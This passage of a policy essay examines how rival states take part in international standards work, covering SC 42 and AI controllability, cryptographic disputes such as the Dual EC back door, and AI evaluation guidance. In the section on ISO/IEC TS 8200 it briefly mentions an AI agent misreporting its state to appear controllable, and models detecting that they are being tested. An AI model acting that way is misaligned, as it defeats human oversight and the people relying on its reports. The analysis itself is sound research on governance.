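There is still reason to think that a seat helps. Members see the drafts, so they can start translating early, and their experts know why the committee chose a particular wording. The drafters of China's version of ISO/IEC 42001 include Sun Ning and Ma Wanzhong. They are presumably the same people ISO/IEC JTC 1 lists, respectively, as the convenor of SC 42's working group on computational approaches and a former project editor. Neither post involved ISO/IEC 42001, but a national committee with members like these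 is better placed to adopt SC 42's work than one that has to start from the published text.

A better study would follow one country across many committees and compare how often it adopts standards from those where it is a P-member, an observer or absent. Countries choose the committees they care about, so the study would also have to examine changes in membership, such as when a member lapses for missing ballots and later returns. The data exist, since ISO publishes committee membership and most national catalogues are searchable. Until someone does this, the most reasonable guess is that participation makes adoption somewhat faster and better informed, while domestic industry and foreign customers mostly decide whether a country adopts a standard at all.

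### Broad or deep

States may also adopt a standard readily because it requires little of them. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made this argument about treaties in 1996, in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* They defined depth as how far an agreement makes states depart from what they would have done without it, and argued that states usually keep their agreements because most are shallow.

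"Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism" (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) concludes that a group that starts with the keenest states and admits others later should end up with deeper cooperation than a group of the same size that admits everyone at the start.

Suppose five states would accept rules on AI risk up to a strictness of 9, 8, 7, 3 and 2 out of 10, respectively. If all five must agree on a single level, the strictest level they can agree on is 2, for a total of 10 points of strictness. The first three can agree on 7 among themselves, for a total of 21. Any state that wants to join later has to accept 7.

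Michael Gilligan replied in 2004 that broad agreements face the trade-off only when every state must commit to the same level. If each state can choose its own level, the two reluctant states can join at 3 and 2 without lowering the others' commitments, and the total is 29.

AI standards fit both models to some extent. Each standard is a single text with the same requirements for everyone, as in the 1998 argument. But ISO/IEC 42001 leaves each organization to set its own criteria for acceptable risk, and countries can modify the standards they adopt, as Russia did with the life cycle standard. This flexibility probably helps explain why members as different as the United States and Russia adopted the same text. It also means two companies with the same certificate may be taking very different risks.

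SC 42's voting rules also make dilution less likely than in the example, because two reluctant members out of 49 can't limit the standard to what they would accept.

### A toy calculation

How much dilution would be worth accepting depends on who joins. As a crude estimate, a standard's effect equals its strictness, on a scale from 0 to 10, times the share of the world's AI computing whose owners follow it.

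Tanner and colleagues report the UN scientific panel's figures for shares of computing, which are about 75% for the United States, about 15% for China and 10% for everyone else. Suppose that Russia and Iran together have 1%, which is a guess and probably too high, and that other countries have the remaining 9%. Suppose also that every developer in a member country follows the standard and that nobody else does.

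| Members | Computing covered | Strictness | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone except China, Russia and Iran | 84% | 10 | 8.4 |
| The same, plus China | 99% | 9 | 8.9 |
| The same, plus China | 99% | 8 | 7.9 |
| The same, plus Russia and Iran but not China | 85% | 10 | 8.5 |
| The same, plus Russia and Iran but not China | 85% | 9.5 | 8.1 |

Bringing in China is worthwhile if it makes the standard a tenth less strict, but not if it makes it a fifth less strict. The break-even loss of strictness is the newcomer's share of computing power divided by the total share covered after it joins. This is 15/99, or about 15%, for China and 1/85, or a little over 1%, for Russia and Iran together, so almost any concession made to bring in those two would be too large. Even if Russia had the entire remaining 10%, it would have less computing power than China.

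The calculation leaves out the fact that some outsiders follow standards they had no vote on. If half of China's developers would follow the standard with China outside, the group would have an effect of about 9.2 without China, and the break-even loss for admitting it would fall from 15% to about 8%. The value of admitting a state therefore depends on how much more likely its developers are to follow a standard because the state had a seat, which the research on participation hasn't measured.

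It also overstates members' compliance. ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary in the United States, and not every American developer follows it. The American share of computing is so large that raising compliance there by 20 percentage points would cover as much as bringing in all of China. Improving American compliance should therefore probably take priority over Russia's seat.

The calculation omits several things, including the reach of open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download and run them. Computing power is a poor guide to that reach, because a model trained on a small share of the world's chips can end up on computers everywhere. Some of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the case for including China is stronger than its 15% share suggests.

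The 1% figure also leaves out the misuse of models trained elsewhere, so it understates how much Russia and Iran matter for cyberattacks or propaganda. That doesn't mean they should help write the standard. A standard for developers does little to restrain a government that wants to misuse a model, and a seat on the committee wouldn't change that government's aims.

The calculation also treats harm as proportional to computing power. If a single careless developer with enough chips could cause a catastrophe, standards covering 99% of computing power might reduce the risk by less than 99%. This is again a much stronger reason to include China, which has companies that can train advanced models, than to include Russia or Iran.

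The time it takes to write a standard also matters. According to the UN panel, the length of the software tasks that AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods for controlling the agents lag behind. ISO/IEC 42001 took about three years, which would allow for five to nine doublings. A strict standard that arrives late may be less useful than a weaker one that arrives on time, whichever countries help to write it.

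### What happened when a safety club removed Russia

Before a ship can get insurance or enter most ports, a classification society has to check that it is seaworthy. The largest societies belong to the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), which agrees minimum technical standards for them. In March 2022, IACS dropped one of its 12 members, the Russian Maritime Register of Shipping.

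That month IACS withdrew the Russian register's membership with immediate effect, calling it "no longer tenable". Claims Journal reports that IACS cited British sanctions, which applied because it is based in the United Kingdom. IACS also expressed deep regret, so it seems to have acted more to comply with the law than to punish a member. Lloyd's Register and Norway's DNV, two of the other members, had already said they were stopping or winding down their Russian business.

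The removal took the register out of the technical work, and IACS had to change the membership of its working groups, but the register could still certify ships. IACS said that the impact would depend on the register's arrangements with shipowners and with the countries where ships are registered, and it let each remaining member decide whether to keep working with the register. Because IACS publishes its common technical requirements, the register can go on applying them, but it can no longer help revise them.

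The remaining members didn't all act alike. In June 2022 Reuters reported that the Indian Register of Shipping, another IACS member, had certified dozens of ships managed by a Dubai subsidiary of Sovcomflot, Russia's largest shipping company. Those ships stayed under an IACS member's standards even though the Russian register had left. In April 2023 the EU further restricted ships that relied on the Russian register by closing its ports to them.

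It is hard to say whether Russian ships became less safe after the split with IACS. In December 2024 two Russian tankers broke up in a storm near the Kerch Strait and spilled fuel oil along the coast. Both were about 50 years old or more and belonged to a type built largely for rivers, so the split, less than three years earlier, can't have had much to do with their condition.

Sanctions have also removed some of the best evidence. The EU has barred Russian-flagged ships from its ports since April 2022, so European inspectors, who used to check them and publish the results, now rarely see them. Ports in Asia still inspect Russian ships. Researchers could use those records to compare ships that stayed with the Russian register to similar ships that moved to another classification society, before and after March 2022. Owners probably moved their newer ships first, so the comparison would have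 to allow for age.

For shipping, the size argument supports the opposite conclusion from the toy calculation. Russia has a large fleet, much of it old, and its tankers pass close to other countries' coasts whether or not their certifier belongs to IACS. A spill would do damage far beyond Russia. Other countries therefore have a stronger safety reason to keep talking to the Russian ship register than to admit Russia to a group that tests advanced AI models, because Russia trains few of them.

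## Technical quality when rivals write standards together

When IACS dropped the Russian register, its working groups lost engineers who know a lot about building ships for ice, and the remaining members no longer had to agree on wording with them. Nobody seems to have measured whether the IACS requirements have got better or worse since. The record is longer for encryption, where American, European, Russian and Chinese cryptographers write standards together in SC 27, the ISO and IEC subcommittee on information security.

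### What rivals might add, and what they might cost

The simplest benefit of including rivals is expertise. In December 2025, more than 100 of the experts registered in SC 42, about one in eight, were Chinese, according to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025). A list of mistakes that Chinese comments corrected, and that the other experts agreed were mistakes, would be much better evidence of quality than a head count.

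Rivals may also review each other's drafts more closely. Delegates who suspect a trick have a reason to check every table in a draft that they might skim if they trusted the country behind it. It would be evidence of this if a rival found errors that friendly countries had missed. Broad membership could also lead tests to cover more languages and conditions.

A committee that can't agree on a number may settle for a word like "reasonable". Someone with all the drafts of a standard could check whether precise requirements became vague, and whose comments came just before the change. Delay is easier to measure, by comparing how long committees with and without rivals take to produce similar documents. The hardest effect to detect is experts staying away, because people who never join a committee submit no comments.

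Most evidence on the technical quality of standards written by rivals is in confidential committee papers. Encryption standards are easier to study because anyone can try to break a published cipher, and a successful attack usually settles the argument about its quality.

### The American cipher that ISO abandoned

In 1977 the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that scrambles a message with a secret key. The key is 56 binary digits long, so there are about 72 quadrillion possible keys. An attacker with a fast enough computer could try them all.

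IBM designed DES, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) reviewed it. According to *The Data Encryption Standard*, an appendix to a 1987 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, IBM shortened the key and changed some internal tables on the NSA's advice. IBM also kept some of its design criteria secret at the NSA's request. Eight of the comments on the proposed standard were complaints that the cipher wasn't secure enough. A Senate committee found in 1978 that the NSA had not tampered with the design, but outsiders couldn't check this.

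ISO began work on a nearly identical international text in 1980. Price (1988) recounts in *Standards for Data Security* that the responsible technical committee met in Washington in May 1986 and asked the ISO Council whether it was wise to publish. The Council abandoned the project when publication was imminent.

This did not keep DES out of ISO's standards. In May 1987 ISO's banking committee published *Approved algorithms for message authentication* (1987), which used DES to check that nobody had altered a payment message. ISO and IEC set up a register of ciphers in 1991, without vouching for their quality. They did not publish a standard recommending particular block ciphers, the family to which DES belongs, until 2005.

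Outside researchers eventually answered both worries, about the altered tables and the short key. Around 1990 two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published a powerful new method of attack, and the altered tables resisted it unusually well. An IBM designer confirmed in 1994 that the team had known of the method and chosen the tables to withstand it. The short key was a real weakness. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours.

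ISO's members were therefore right not to endorse DES for the long term, but the weakness was already known. People outside the committee had been criticizing its short key since the 1970s.

### The random number generator with a possible back door

Encryption software needs random numbers to make its keys, and if an attacker can predict them, even a very strong cipher is useless. The NSA designed a random number generator called Dual EC. ISO standardized it in November 2005, before the US standards institute NIST did, according to Ashur and Luykx's slides for *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck*.

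The generator used two fixed points on a mathematical curve, P and Q, which the standard published. At each step it multiplied a secret value by P to get the next secret value, and by Q to get its output. Working backwards from the output is practically impossible, so the output should reveal nothing about the secret value.

But if whoever chose the points had made P equal to d times Q and kept the number d, they could take one output, guess the few digits that the generator leaves off, and multiply by d to get the generator's next secret value. From that value they could calculate every later output.

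Microsoft researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed this out in 2007. They couldn't prove that anyone had d, but the standard didn't explain where P and Q came from. In 2013, press reports based on documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden indicated that the NSA had planted the weakness. In one of the documents, the agency called getting its generator through the standards process "a challenge in finesse". NIST and ISO have since dropped the generator.

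Two members of the American committee working on the same generator had known about the back door earlier. They worked for the Canadian company Certicom, and in January 2005 they applied for a patent that described the back door and a way to avoid it. They had learned of the back door through the committee, but the generator still became a standard.

Having rivals in SC 27 didn't help either, even though Russia and China had a strong interest in spotting an American back door. Both were participating members by 2013 and had probably been so in 2005. One explanation is that many national bodies, however suspicious they are, lack the experts to judge every proposal, so they abstain or approve by default. Dual EC was also only one of several generators in a long document.

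### Simon and Speck

In 2013 the NSA published Simon and Speck, two new families of ciphers for small devices with little computing power. In the autumn of 2014 the American delegation proposed them to SC 27, whose members by then knew about Dual EC.

By April 2015, four national bodies had answered SC 27's request for views on the ciphers. The United States and Russia supported them, and Norway and Germany opposed them, which is almost the opposite of what you would expect from rivalry. By 2017, delegates from Japan and Israel were also openly suspicious, Reuters reported at the time.

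The dispute was mostly about safety margins. A cipher like Simon repeats a simple scrambling step, called a round, many times. Researchers try to break versions with fewer rounds, and the margin is the share of rounds beyond the longest version they have broken. The designers said their margins averaged about 30% and were always above 25%, but for years they published no explanation of how they had chosen the number of rounds. SC 27's experts kept asking, and in April 2017 the NSA sent them a paper.

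The experts then did the sum using the NSA's own figures. One version of Simon has 36 rounds:

- The simplest kind of attack works through 16 rounds.
- The designers estimated that combining many such attacks might add half as much again, which makes 24.
- An attacker can usually gain one more round at each end, which makes 26.

This leaves 10 rounds out of 36, a margin of about 28%. Most other versions of Simon had smaller margins, some as low as 12.5%, and no version of Speck had more than 18.2%. The NSA then changed its figure from "half as much again" to a quarter, saying readers had misunderstood the original. But one of the designers' private messages to an ISO expert seemed to support the higher figure.

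The process also looked bad because the ciphers' designers were the project's editors. SC 27 cancelled the project in April 2018, after about three and a half years.

Nobody had broken the full ciphers, so saying that SC 27 caught a flaw would be an exaggeration. NSA cryptographers said they knew of no way for anyone, including the agency, to exploit them. SC 27 may have rejected two good ciphers because its members no longer trusted the NSA. Still, the demand for an explanation would have been reasonable whoever had designed them.

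University researchers did most of the published analysis, and some of them sat in SC 27 as national experts. Their seats let them insist on answers before a vote, which outside researchers couldn't do. The objecting countries also shared enough allies with the United States that they were hard to dismiss as hostile.

But the rejection applied only to one committee. In November 2018, seven months later, ISO published standards from another subcommittee that use Simon and Speck in radio tags, as NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update* announced. Harsh review by one committee is much less effective if the designer can take the same design to another.

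### The pattern in the Russian table

Russia's national cryptographic algorithms include Streebog, a hash function that turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, and Kuznyechik, a block cipher. Both use the same substitution table, which replaces each of the 256 possible values of a byte with another. The table stops an attacker from solving for the key with ordinary algebra, so its origin matters. The Russian designers indicated that they had found it by random search.

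In 2016 Alex Biryukov, Léo Perrin and Aleksei Udovenko, then at the University of Luxembourg, showed that the Russian table had a hidden structure, and in 2019 Perrin found a much simpler description of it. Mathematicians can sort the 256 values into neat groups, and the table sends nearly all the values in one group to another. Of about 2 to the power of 1,684 possible tables, at most about 2 to the power of 83 have this pattern. The chance of getting one at random is at most about one in 2 to the power of 1,600, so the designers must have put the pattern there, despite what they told other experts.

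The pattern in Streebog and Kuznyechik isn't necessarily a back door. Perrin had no attack that used it, and the DES tables had also looked suspicious before they turned out to be unusually strong. But the designers hadn't given a convincing reason for the pattern.

SC 27 reacted unevenly. It included Streebog in the ISO and IEC hash function standard in 2018, two years after the first paper on the table. After Perrin's second paper, it put off a decision on Kuznyechik, and apparently has never added it to the block cipher standard. Streebog stayed in the hash function standard, with the same table. In 2021 ISO and IEC added a Chinese cipher, SM4, to the block cipher standard, so SC 27 wasn't simply refusing ciphers from rival states.

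Outside researchers were able to find the pattern because Russia had published the algorithm as a national standard before any vote in ISO.

These four cases suggest that researchers who can read and attack a published design find most of the technical problems, while members decide whether the findings matter. The cases may overstate the role of outsiders, since a flaw that delegates quietly corrected in a draft would not have become well known. But SC 27 had members from rival states in each of the later disputes, and their presence didn't reliably produce harsh review. Distrust of a particular author, combined with the training to examine the design, seems to have done much more to produce it.

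### A Chinese-led text on controlling AI

AI safety standards are harder for outsiders to check than ciphers, because a definition can't be tested by trying to break it. ISO/IEC TS 8200, on the controllability of AI systems, is a good one to examine. SESEC lists it among six published SC 42 documents led by Chinese experts, and it addresses a central concern of AI safety, how a person can take over, correct or stop a system. It costs 159 Swiss francs, which probably discourages casual critics.

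ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) defines a system as controllable if it can show its state to a controller well enough for the controller to control it, and if it accepts and carries out the controller's instructions. A warehouse robot would qualify if it showed whether it was moving, idle or stuck, and stopped when an operator pressed a stop button.

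The document adds general requirements, separate requirements for systems that continue to learn, a scale of controllability levels, and guidance on testing whether the controls work.

Some of the document's guidance is precise enough for an auditor to check. Designers should make sure that each state of a system lasts long enough to test, that qualified people can observe it through logs or similar means, and that a defined set of operations can bring it about. The document also counts uncertain states as unsafe, a cautious choice that settles many arguments in advance.

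Other parts are much weaker. A "safe state" is one that neither has nor leads to "unwanted consequences or loss of control", but an engineer can't verify this without knowing the future, and it isn't clear whose wishes determine what is "unwanted". Ideally, a person should be able to take over within "reasonable" limits of time, but a reasonable time differs greatly between a car and a loan-approval system.

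The approach suits robots and vehicles better than large language models, because an engineer can list the states of a lift but nobody can sort a language model's billions of parameters into safe and unsafe. The first condition also assumes that the state on display is the true one, so an AI agent that misreported what it was doing might seem to meet the condition while defeating its purpose. These limits are partly a matter of timing. AI Standards Hub's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) dates the pre-draft stage to August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out.

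The definitions contain no obvious Chinese policy. They describe controllability as a technical prerequisite of human oversight, which the EU's AI Act also requires for high-risk systems. The document defines a controller as any "authorized" human or other external agent but leaves open who does the authorizing. Critics could object to this omission, though a text written without Chinese participation might easily have done the same.

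It is hard to tell whether compromise between rivals made the text vague, because a standard that covers every kind of AI system in every kind of organization would be vague anyway. Later Chinese work suggests that SC 42's documents are often too general for the countries that write them. SESEC reports that China's own standard on assessing AI risk management, published in October 2025, draws on SC 42's risk guidance but adds its own risk levels and a way to calculate them.

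China leads SC 42's work on guidance about the risks of generative AI, and engineers from Alibaba Cloud are contributing to it. They are also drafting a Chinese national standard based on the international framework. One of them said that the technical specifications were unlikely to be directly applicable in China, and that the changes would be too large for the result to count as an adoption. Many Chinese experts wanted to publish the national version first. If the country leading an international text plans to rewrite it this heavily for its own use, the text may be a poor guide to what any country will do.

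### The International Network's guidance

The International Network's first best practice document is a useful comparison, though only a rough one because the two documents have different purposes. The Network's document covers tests in which software, often another language model, grades the answers. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) dates the Network's document to 24 July 2026.

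| | ISO/IEC TS 8200 | The Network's guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Control of AI systems of every kind | Automated tests of language models |
| Time taken | 32 months from the pre-draft stage | About 7 months from the San Diego workshop |
| Approval | Vote of national bodies | Agreement among ten members |
| A precise rule | Uncertain states count as unsafe | Tuning and final test questions must not overlap |
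| A vague point | How quickly a person should be able to take over | What evaluators with little money should do first |
| Price | 159 Swiss francs | Free |

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) is much more precise about what a tester should do. It recommends splitting a test's questions into three separate sets. Evaluators explore how the model behaves on two to five questions, adjust their prompts and settings on 70 to 80% of the questions, and use the remaining 20 to 30% only for the final result. Otherwise they may tune their prompts to those questions and report a score that the model wouldn't get on new ones.

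With 500 questions, an evaluator might explore with 4, tune with 370 and report on 126. If the model gets 70% of those 126 right, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, compared with about 4 for all 500. The rule therefore keeps tuning from inflating the score but makes the score less precise. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and accepts that a very large test can use a smaller share for tuning.

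It also tells evaluators to check automated graders against human judgment on a sample of answers, record which company hosted the model, and report any sign that the model detected that it was being tested. Two laboratories that followed all this would be much more likely to get the same result.

The Network's speed is less impressive than it looks because it began with a good deal of finished work, notably the draft of NIST AI 800-2. NIST said in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the preliminary consensus from San Diego reflected many of its AI center's own efforts. Members agree quickly when one of them has already written much of the text and the others broadly like it.

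The Network also chose a fairly easy subject. The guidance excludes tests of AI agents, attempts to get round a model's safeguards, studies of whether a model helps people do dangerous things, and tests of how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do. These tests probably matter most for severe harm.

The members publish the questions they haven't settled, which ISO committees rarely do in their standards. In February 2026 they published eight areas of consensus and five open questions, which AISI lists. Individual institutes have since written about three of the questions. The other two are whether evaluators should work from a theory of how the thing they measure could cause harm, and how flexible report templates should be. According to the July guidance, nobody has a reliable way to detect that a model suspects it is being tested unless the suspicion appears in its output.

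The members agree on testing across languages and cultures, but the July guidance has no method for doing so. Broader membership would help, since a Russian or Iranian laboratory could check the translations and write questions that a native speaker would ask. But the members could also get much of this help from Russian and Persian speakers in their own countries.

SC 42 is working on a closer equivalent, ISO/IEC 42119-8. According to MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks and contributes to the work, the standard covers how to build a good benchmark and how to assess generative AI, including by red teaming. Once it is published, readers will be able to compare the text written by ten governments that chose each other with one on nearly the same subject from a committee that includes Russia and China.

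### Research on committees and quality

No study appears to have measured how the mix of countries on a standards committee affects the quality of its work. The closest study on AI is *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), which compares three possible groups: the signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI safety, a group built around the United States and China, and a broad membership like SC 42's. It rates the Seoul signatories high on responsiveness and expertise and low on legitimacy, but these ratings are based on judgment rather than measurement. The high rating for expertise also seems generous because the group lacks China, which has some of the world's strongest AI developers.

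The evidence on speed is better. Timothy Simcoe (2012) studied the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical rules, during the 1990s and early 2000s. As companies with money at stake joined the previously mostly academic group, it took longer to agree on standards. Documents that didn't set standards slowed down much less, which suggests that conflicting interests, not just a heavier workload, caused the delay. Governments on opposite sides of a trade war presumably have conflicting interests too, although the companies in Simcoe's study were often from the same country.

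A study of Wikipedia is the best evidence that political opponents can produce better work together than like-minded people. Feng Shi, Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues (2019) estimated editors' political leanings from their editing records and found that articles with a balanced mix of left-wing and right-wing editors were of higher quality than those with editors from one side. The effect was clearest for political articles but also appeared for science articles. The mixed groups argued more, and their arguments focused more on the content.

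Wikipedia differs from SC 42 in ways that probably matter. Its editors are volunteers, not delegates with instructions from home, and anyone can read their arguments. They can reverse a bad edit in seconds, while correcting a published standard can take years. Editors whose views differed appealed to Wikipedia's policies more often, so the benefit may depend on having rules that both sides accept.

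A heavy workload could harm technical quality as much as rivalry does, even in a committee whose members are all allies. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 has 61 projects under way, and in its *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2025), its leaders said they expected to keep facing the challenge of expanding the program while finishing existing projects efficiently and well. They responded with training for editors and a group on how to write better proposals, and they surveyed national bodies about their difficulties, which included too many calls.

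## Politicization, and arrangements meant to contain it

Politicization is usually deliberate, unlike the weakening of standards that can result from SC 42's heavy workload. People who worry about politicization often cite two sets of Chinese proposals at the ITU, one on facial recognition and the other on a new internet protocol.

### Facial recognition and street lights

In December 2019 the Financial Times reported that ZTE, Dahua, China Telecom and other Chinese companies were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video monitoring. By its account, Chinese companies had made every submission to the ITU on surveillance technology in the previous three years. The facial recognition draft described uses ranging from police checks in public places to confirming that employees had come to work.

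Human rights groups objected that the facial recognition draft was closer to policy than to a technical specification. They also worried that it would be widely adopted, since governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt ITU standards when they lack the staff to write their own. In June 2019 the ITU had already approved a text on smart street lights, proposed by ZTE and China Telecom, that covered video monitoring. It is less clear what became of the facial recognition draft.

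Western governments don't seem to have lost a vote on any of this, since two determined member states could have stopped even a purely technical draft, and one could have blocked a text with policy implications. More likely, few Western officials or engineers attended, because American and European companies do most of their standards work elsewhere.

A method for measuring how often a system misidentifies people of different skin colors is a technical matter, but a list of suitable police uses is a policy choice, whichever country proposes it.

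### A new internet protocol

In September 2019 Huawei, China Mobile, China Unicom and China's industry ministry presented a plan called New IP to the ITU. The Internet Protocol (IP) is the set of rules computers use to address data and send it to each other. Huawei argued that future uses such as remote surgery would need guaranteed delivery times, which the present protocol can't provide.

Critics thought the design would give governments more control over their networks. The Financial Times reported in March 2020 that it included a "shut up command" that would let a central part of the network cut off traffic to or from an address. Huawei said the work was purely technical.

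The United Kingdom, Sweden and the United States opposed the plan, and Russia supported it, according to the newspaper. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the existing protocol, replied to the ITU that month. It saw no evidence that the internet needed a new design and said engineers could extend the present one. The ITU's study groups did not adopt New IP, although some of its ideas came back under other names.

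The engineers objected that nobody had shown a need for New IP, and that objection would have applied even if a country other than China had proposed it. Governments, however, lined up largely according to their alliances, which looks like politicization.

### Disputes that no expulsion would have prevented

The sanctioned states played a small part in both cases. Russia backed New IP, but the Chinese company Huawei wrote it, and nobody proposes to expel China from the ITU.

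Some of the worst fights in JTC 1, SC 42's parent committee, didn't involve a sanctioned state as a main party. In 2007 Microsoft wanted an international standard for its Office file formats. The industry association Ecma had already approved the text, about 6,000 pages long, and submitted it to JTC 1 on a fast track. Several countries became P-members shortly before the ballot. In Sweden, more than 20 companies, many of them Microsoft partners, joined the national committee at the last minute. The Swedish standards body then cancelled its own vote, officially because one company had voted twice.

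The draft failed in September 2007, with 53% of the P-members' votes in favor and 26% of all votes against. After a meeting to deal with more than 3,500 comments, it passed the next spring with 75% in favor and 14% against. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed and lost.

The United States and China had an earlier dispute over WAPI, a Chinese security standard for wireless devices. In 2003 China announced that wireless devices sold there would have to use WAPI, which would have forced foreign manufacturers to work with selected Chinese companies. It suspended the requirement after American protests and took WAPI to ISO and IEC, whose members rejected it in 2006 in favor of a rival from the American association IEEE. China complained about the process, saying among other things that some of its experts couldn't get US visas. In 2021 ISO and IEC added WAPI's cipher, now called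 SM4, to their block cipher standard.

Russia led a dispute of this kind at a 2012 ITU treaty conference in Dubai, before the sanctions over Ukraine. It and several Arab states proposed giving governments more say over internet addresses. They withdrew the proposal, but a resolution attached to the final treaty still mentioned the internet. Of the 144 delegations entitled to sign, 55 did not, including those of the United States and Britain. This left two groups of countries under different versions of the same treaty.

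### American policy since 2025

The US government has long treated standards as a field of competition. The Biden administration warned in its 2023 standards strategy that rivals were using standards bodies for military and authoritarian ends. The language has become blunter since 2025. When the Commerce Department renamed its AI safety institute CAISI in June 2025, it told the center to help ensure "US dominance of international AI standards".

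The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 criticized Chinese companies for trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance, and it told officials to use international bodies to counter authoritarian influence. In February 2026, NIST also listed countering authoritarian influence among its reasons for CAISI's participation in the International Network, along with promoting innovation and reflecting American values.

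The Network's guidance on testing does not so far reflect the stated political purpose. Its advice to keep tuning questions apart from final questions would be the same if a Chinese laboratory had written it. The policy probably affects who can join more than it affects the guidance, because it would be awkward for CAISI to invite a Chinese government institute into a group that it attends to counter authoritarian influence.

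American policy also makes allies nervous. Tanner and colleagues report that some members of Pax Silica, the US-led supply chain initiative, wanted reassurance about access to American models after the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. Governments that depend on another country's models have a reason to want standards that country doesn't control.

### Drezner's prediction

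Daniel Drezner, a political scientist, argued in *All Politics Is Global* (2007) that the great powers largely determine what happens to international rules, whatever forum they use. By great powers he meant states with very large internal markets, which at the time were the United States and the European Union. Companies everywhere want to sell in those markets, so other countries tend to follow the great powers' rules.

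| | Other countries mostly agree with the great powers | Other countries mostly disagree |
|---|---|---|
| The great powers agree | Harmonized standards, which nearly everyone follows | Club standards, which the great powers write in a small group and press on others |
| The great powers disagree | Rival standards, as each power recruits allies | Sham standards, which governments sign but don't enforce |

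The reasoning depends on how much a country would lose by switching. Suppose a common format for reporting test results would be worth 5 to the United States and 5 to China, and either would lose 3 by adopting the other's format. Even the country that switched would gain 2, so they should end up with one format, though they might argue for a while about whose. Now suppose the subject is which political questions a model must refuse to answer. A common rule would again be worth 5 to each, but the country that switched would lose 9. Each does better with its own rule, and no change in the committee's membership or procedure alters that.

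China has joined the United States and Europe as a great power in AI, and whether their standards converge varies by subject. All three have adopted ISO/IEC 42001, which looks like harmonization, although the EU also has EN 18286. On model testing, the International Network's guidance and the Chinese initiative at the ITU could become rival standards.

After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, Donald Trump said the two had agreed on at least "minimum guardrails" for AI but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). This is the best candidate for an empty agreement, since it can't constrain anyone unless officials later define "minimum."

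Drezner's theory is easy to fit to events afterwards, because people usually infer what a great power wanted from what it did. A fairer test would be to predict an outcome in advance, and standards for AI agents would be a good subject, since some experts at the Brookings discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarize thought the United States and China might split on them. There is some evidence against a split so far, as Alibaba and Baidu both support the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in 2024 for connecting models to outside tools. Companies have a minor role in the theory, but here they seem to have settled on a common protocol before their governments took a position.

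If Drezner is right, Russia's vote in SC 42 matters very little. Russia's market is too small to pull other countries toward its rules, so it can mainly support another country's side. Expelling Russia wouldn't bring the United States and China closer to agreement.

### Where excluded states and companies go

An excluded state still needs standards, and it often turns to another forum or builds one. After Western governments threatened in 2014 to cut Russia off from SWIFT, the Russian central bank started its own bank messaging system. That system let Russia keep domestic payments running when the EU cut several Russian banks off from SWIFT in 2022.

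Companies do the same. In May 2019, after the US government put Huawei on the Entity List, the Wi-Fi Alliance restricted Huawei's participation and the SD Association, which writes memory card standards, dropped it as a member. Both reversed their decisions within days or weeks. In September 2020, Huawei and dozens of other Chinese companies formed the SparkLink Alliance, which has since produced NearLink, a short-range wireless standard that competes with Bluetooth. Huawei might have wanted its own standard anyway, but it had seen in 2019 how quickly it could lose access to existing ones.

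The foundation behind RISC-V, an open design for computer chips, moved from the United States to Switzerland in 2020 because members worried about political disruption, although no government had restricted its work.

For AI, BRICS is the obvious alternative, as Russia, China and Iran all belong to it. In December 2024 Vladimir Putin announced an AI alliance of organizations from BRICS and other countries. But it's hard to say how much of this results from exclusion, since China founded WAICO despite having a seat in ISO, IEC and the ITU.

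Comparing how one country acts on different subjects gives a better clue. China adopted ISO/IEC 42001, a standard from a committee in which it votes. The International Network hasn't invited China to take part in its work on testing advanced models, and China has started its own initiative on that subject. This fits the view that exclusion produces rivals, but China is also unusually strong in the ITU and might have chosen to work there even if it had been invited.

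### Letting outsiders into part of the work

Several proposals aim to get some of the benefits of broad membership without all the drawbacks, for example by giving outsiders a limited role. Shortly before the International Network first met in November 2024, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) proposed three tiers of membership. Core members would vote and see everything, associate members would join working groups without a vote, and observers would join particular projects.

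China could be an associate member, which would let the others discuss AI safety with it but not human rights. Or the Network could leave out the Chinese government and invite particular people or institutes as observers. Adan and colleagues name three possible institutes:

- Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, which studies policy and whose leaders have spoken about extreme risks from AI.
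- The Shanghai AI Lab, a government-backed laboratory that built OpenCompass, a widely used platform for testing models, and SALAD-Bench, a safety test that covers biological, chemical and cyber weapons.
- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which tests models on its own platform and belongs to the industry ministry.

They suggest that temporary project groups would suit Chinese institutes best. If the cooperation went badly, it would end with the project, and the members would know more when they next had to decide whether to cooperate.

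The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, shows that graded membership can work. It suspended Russia in February 2023, barring it from meetings, but Russia must still apply the group's standards and remains in its Eurasian regional body. Britain similarly invited Chinese officials to some sessions of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park but not others.

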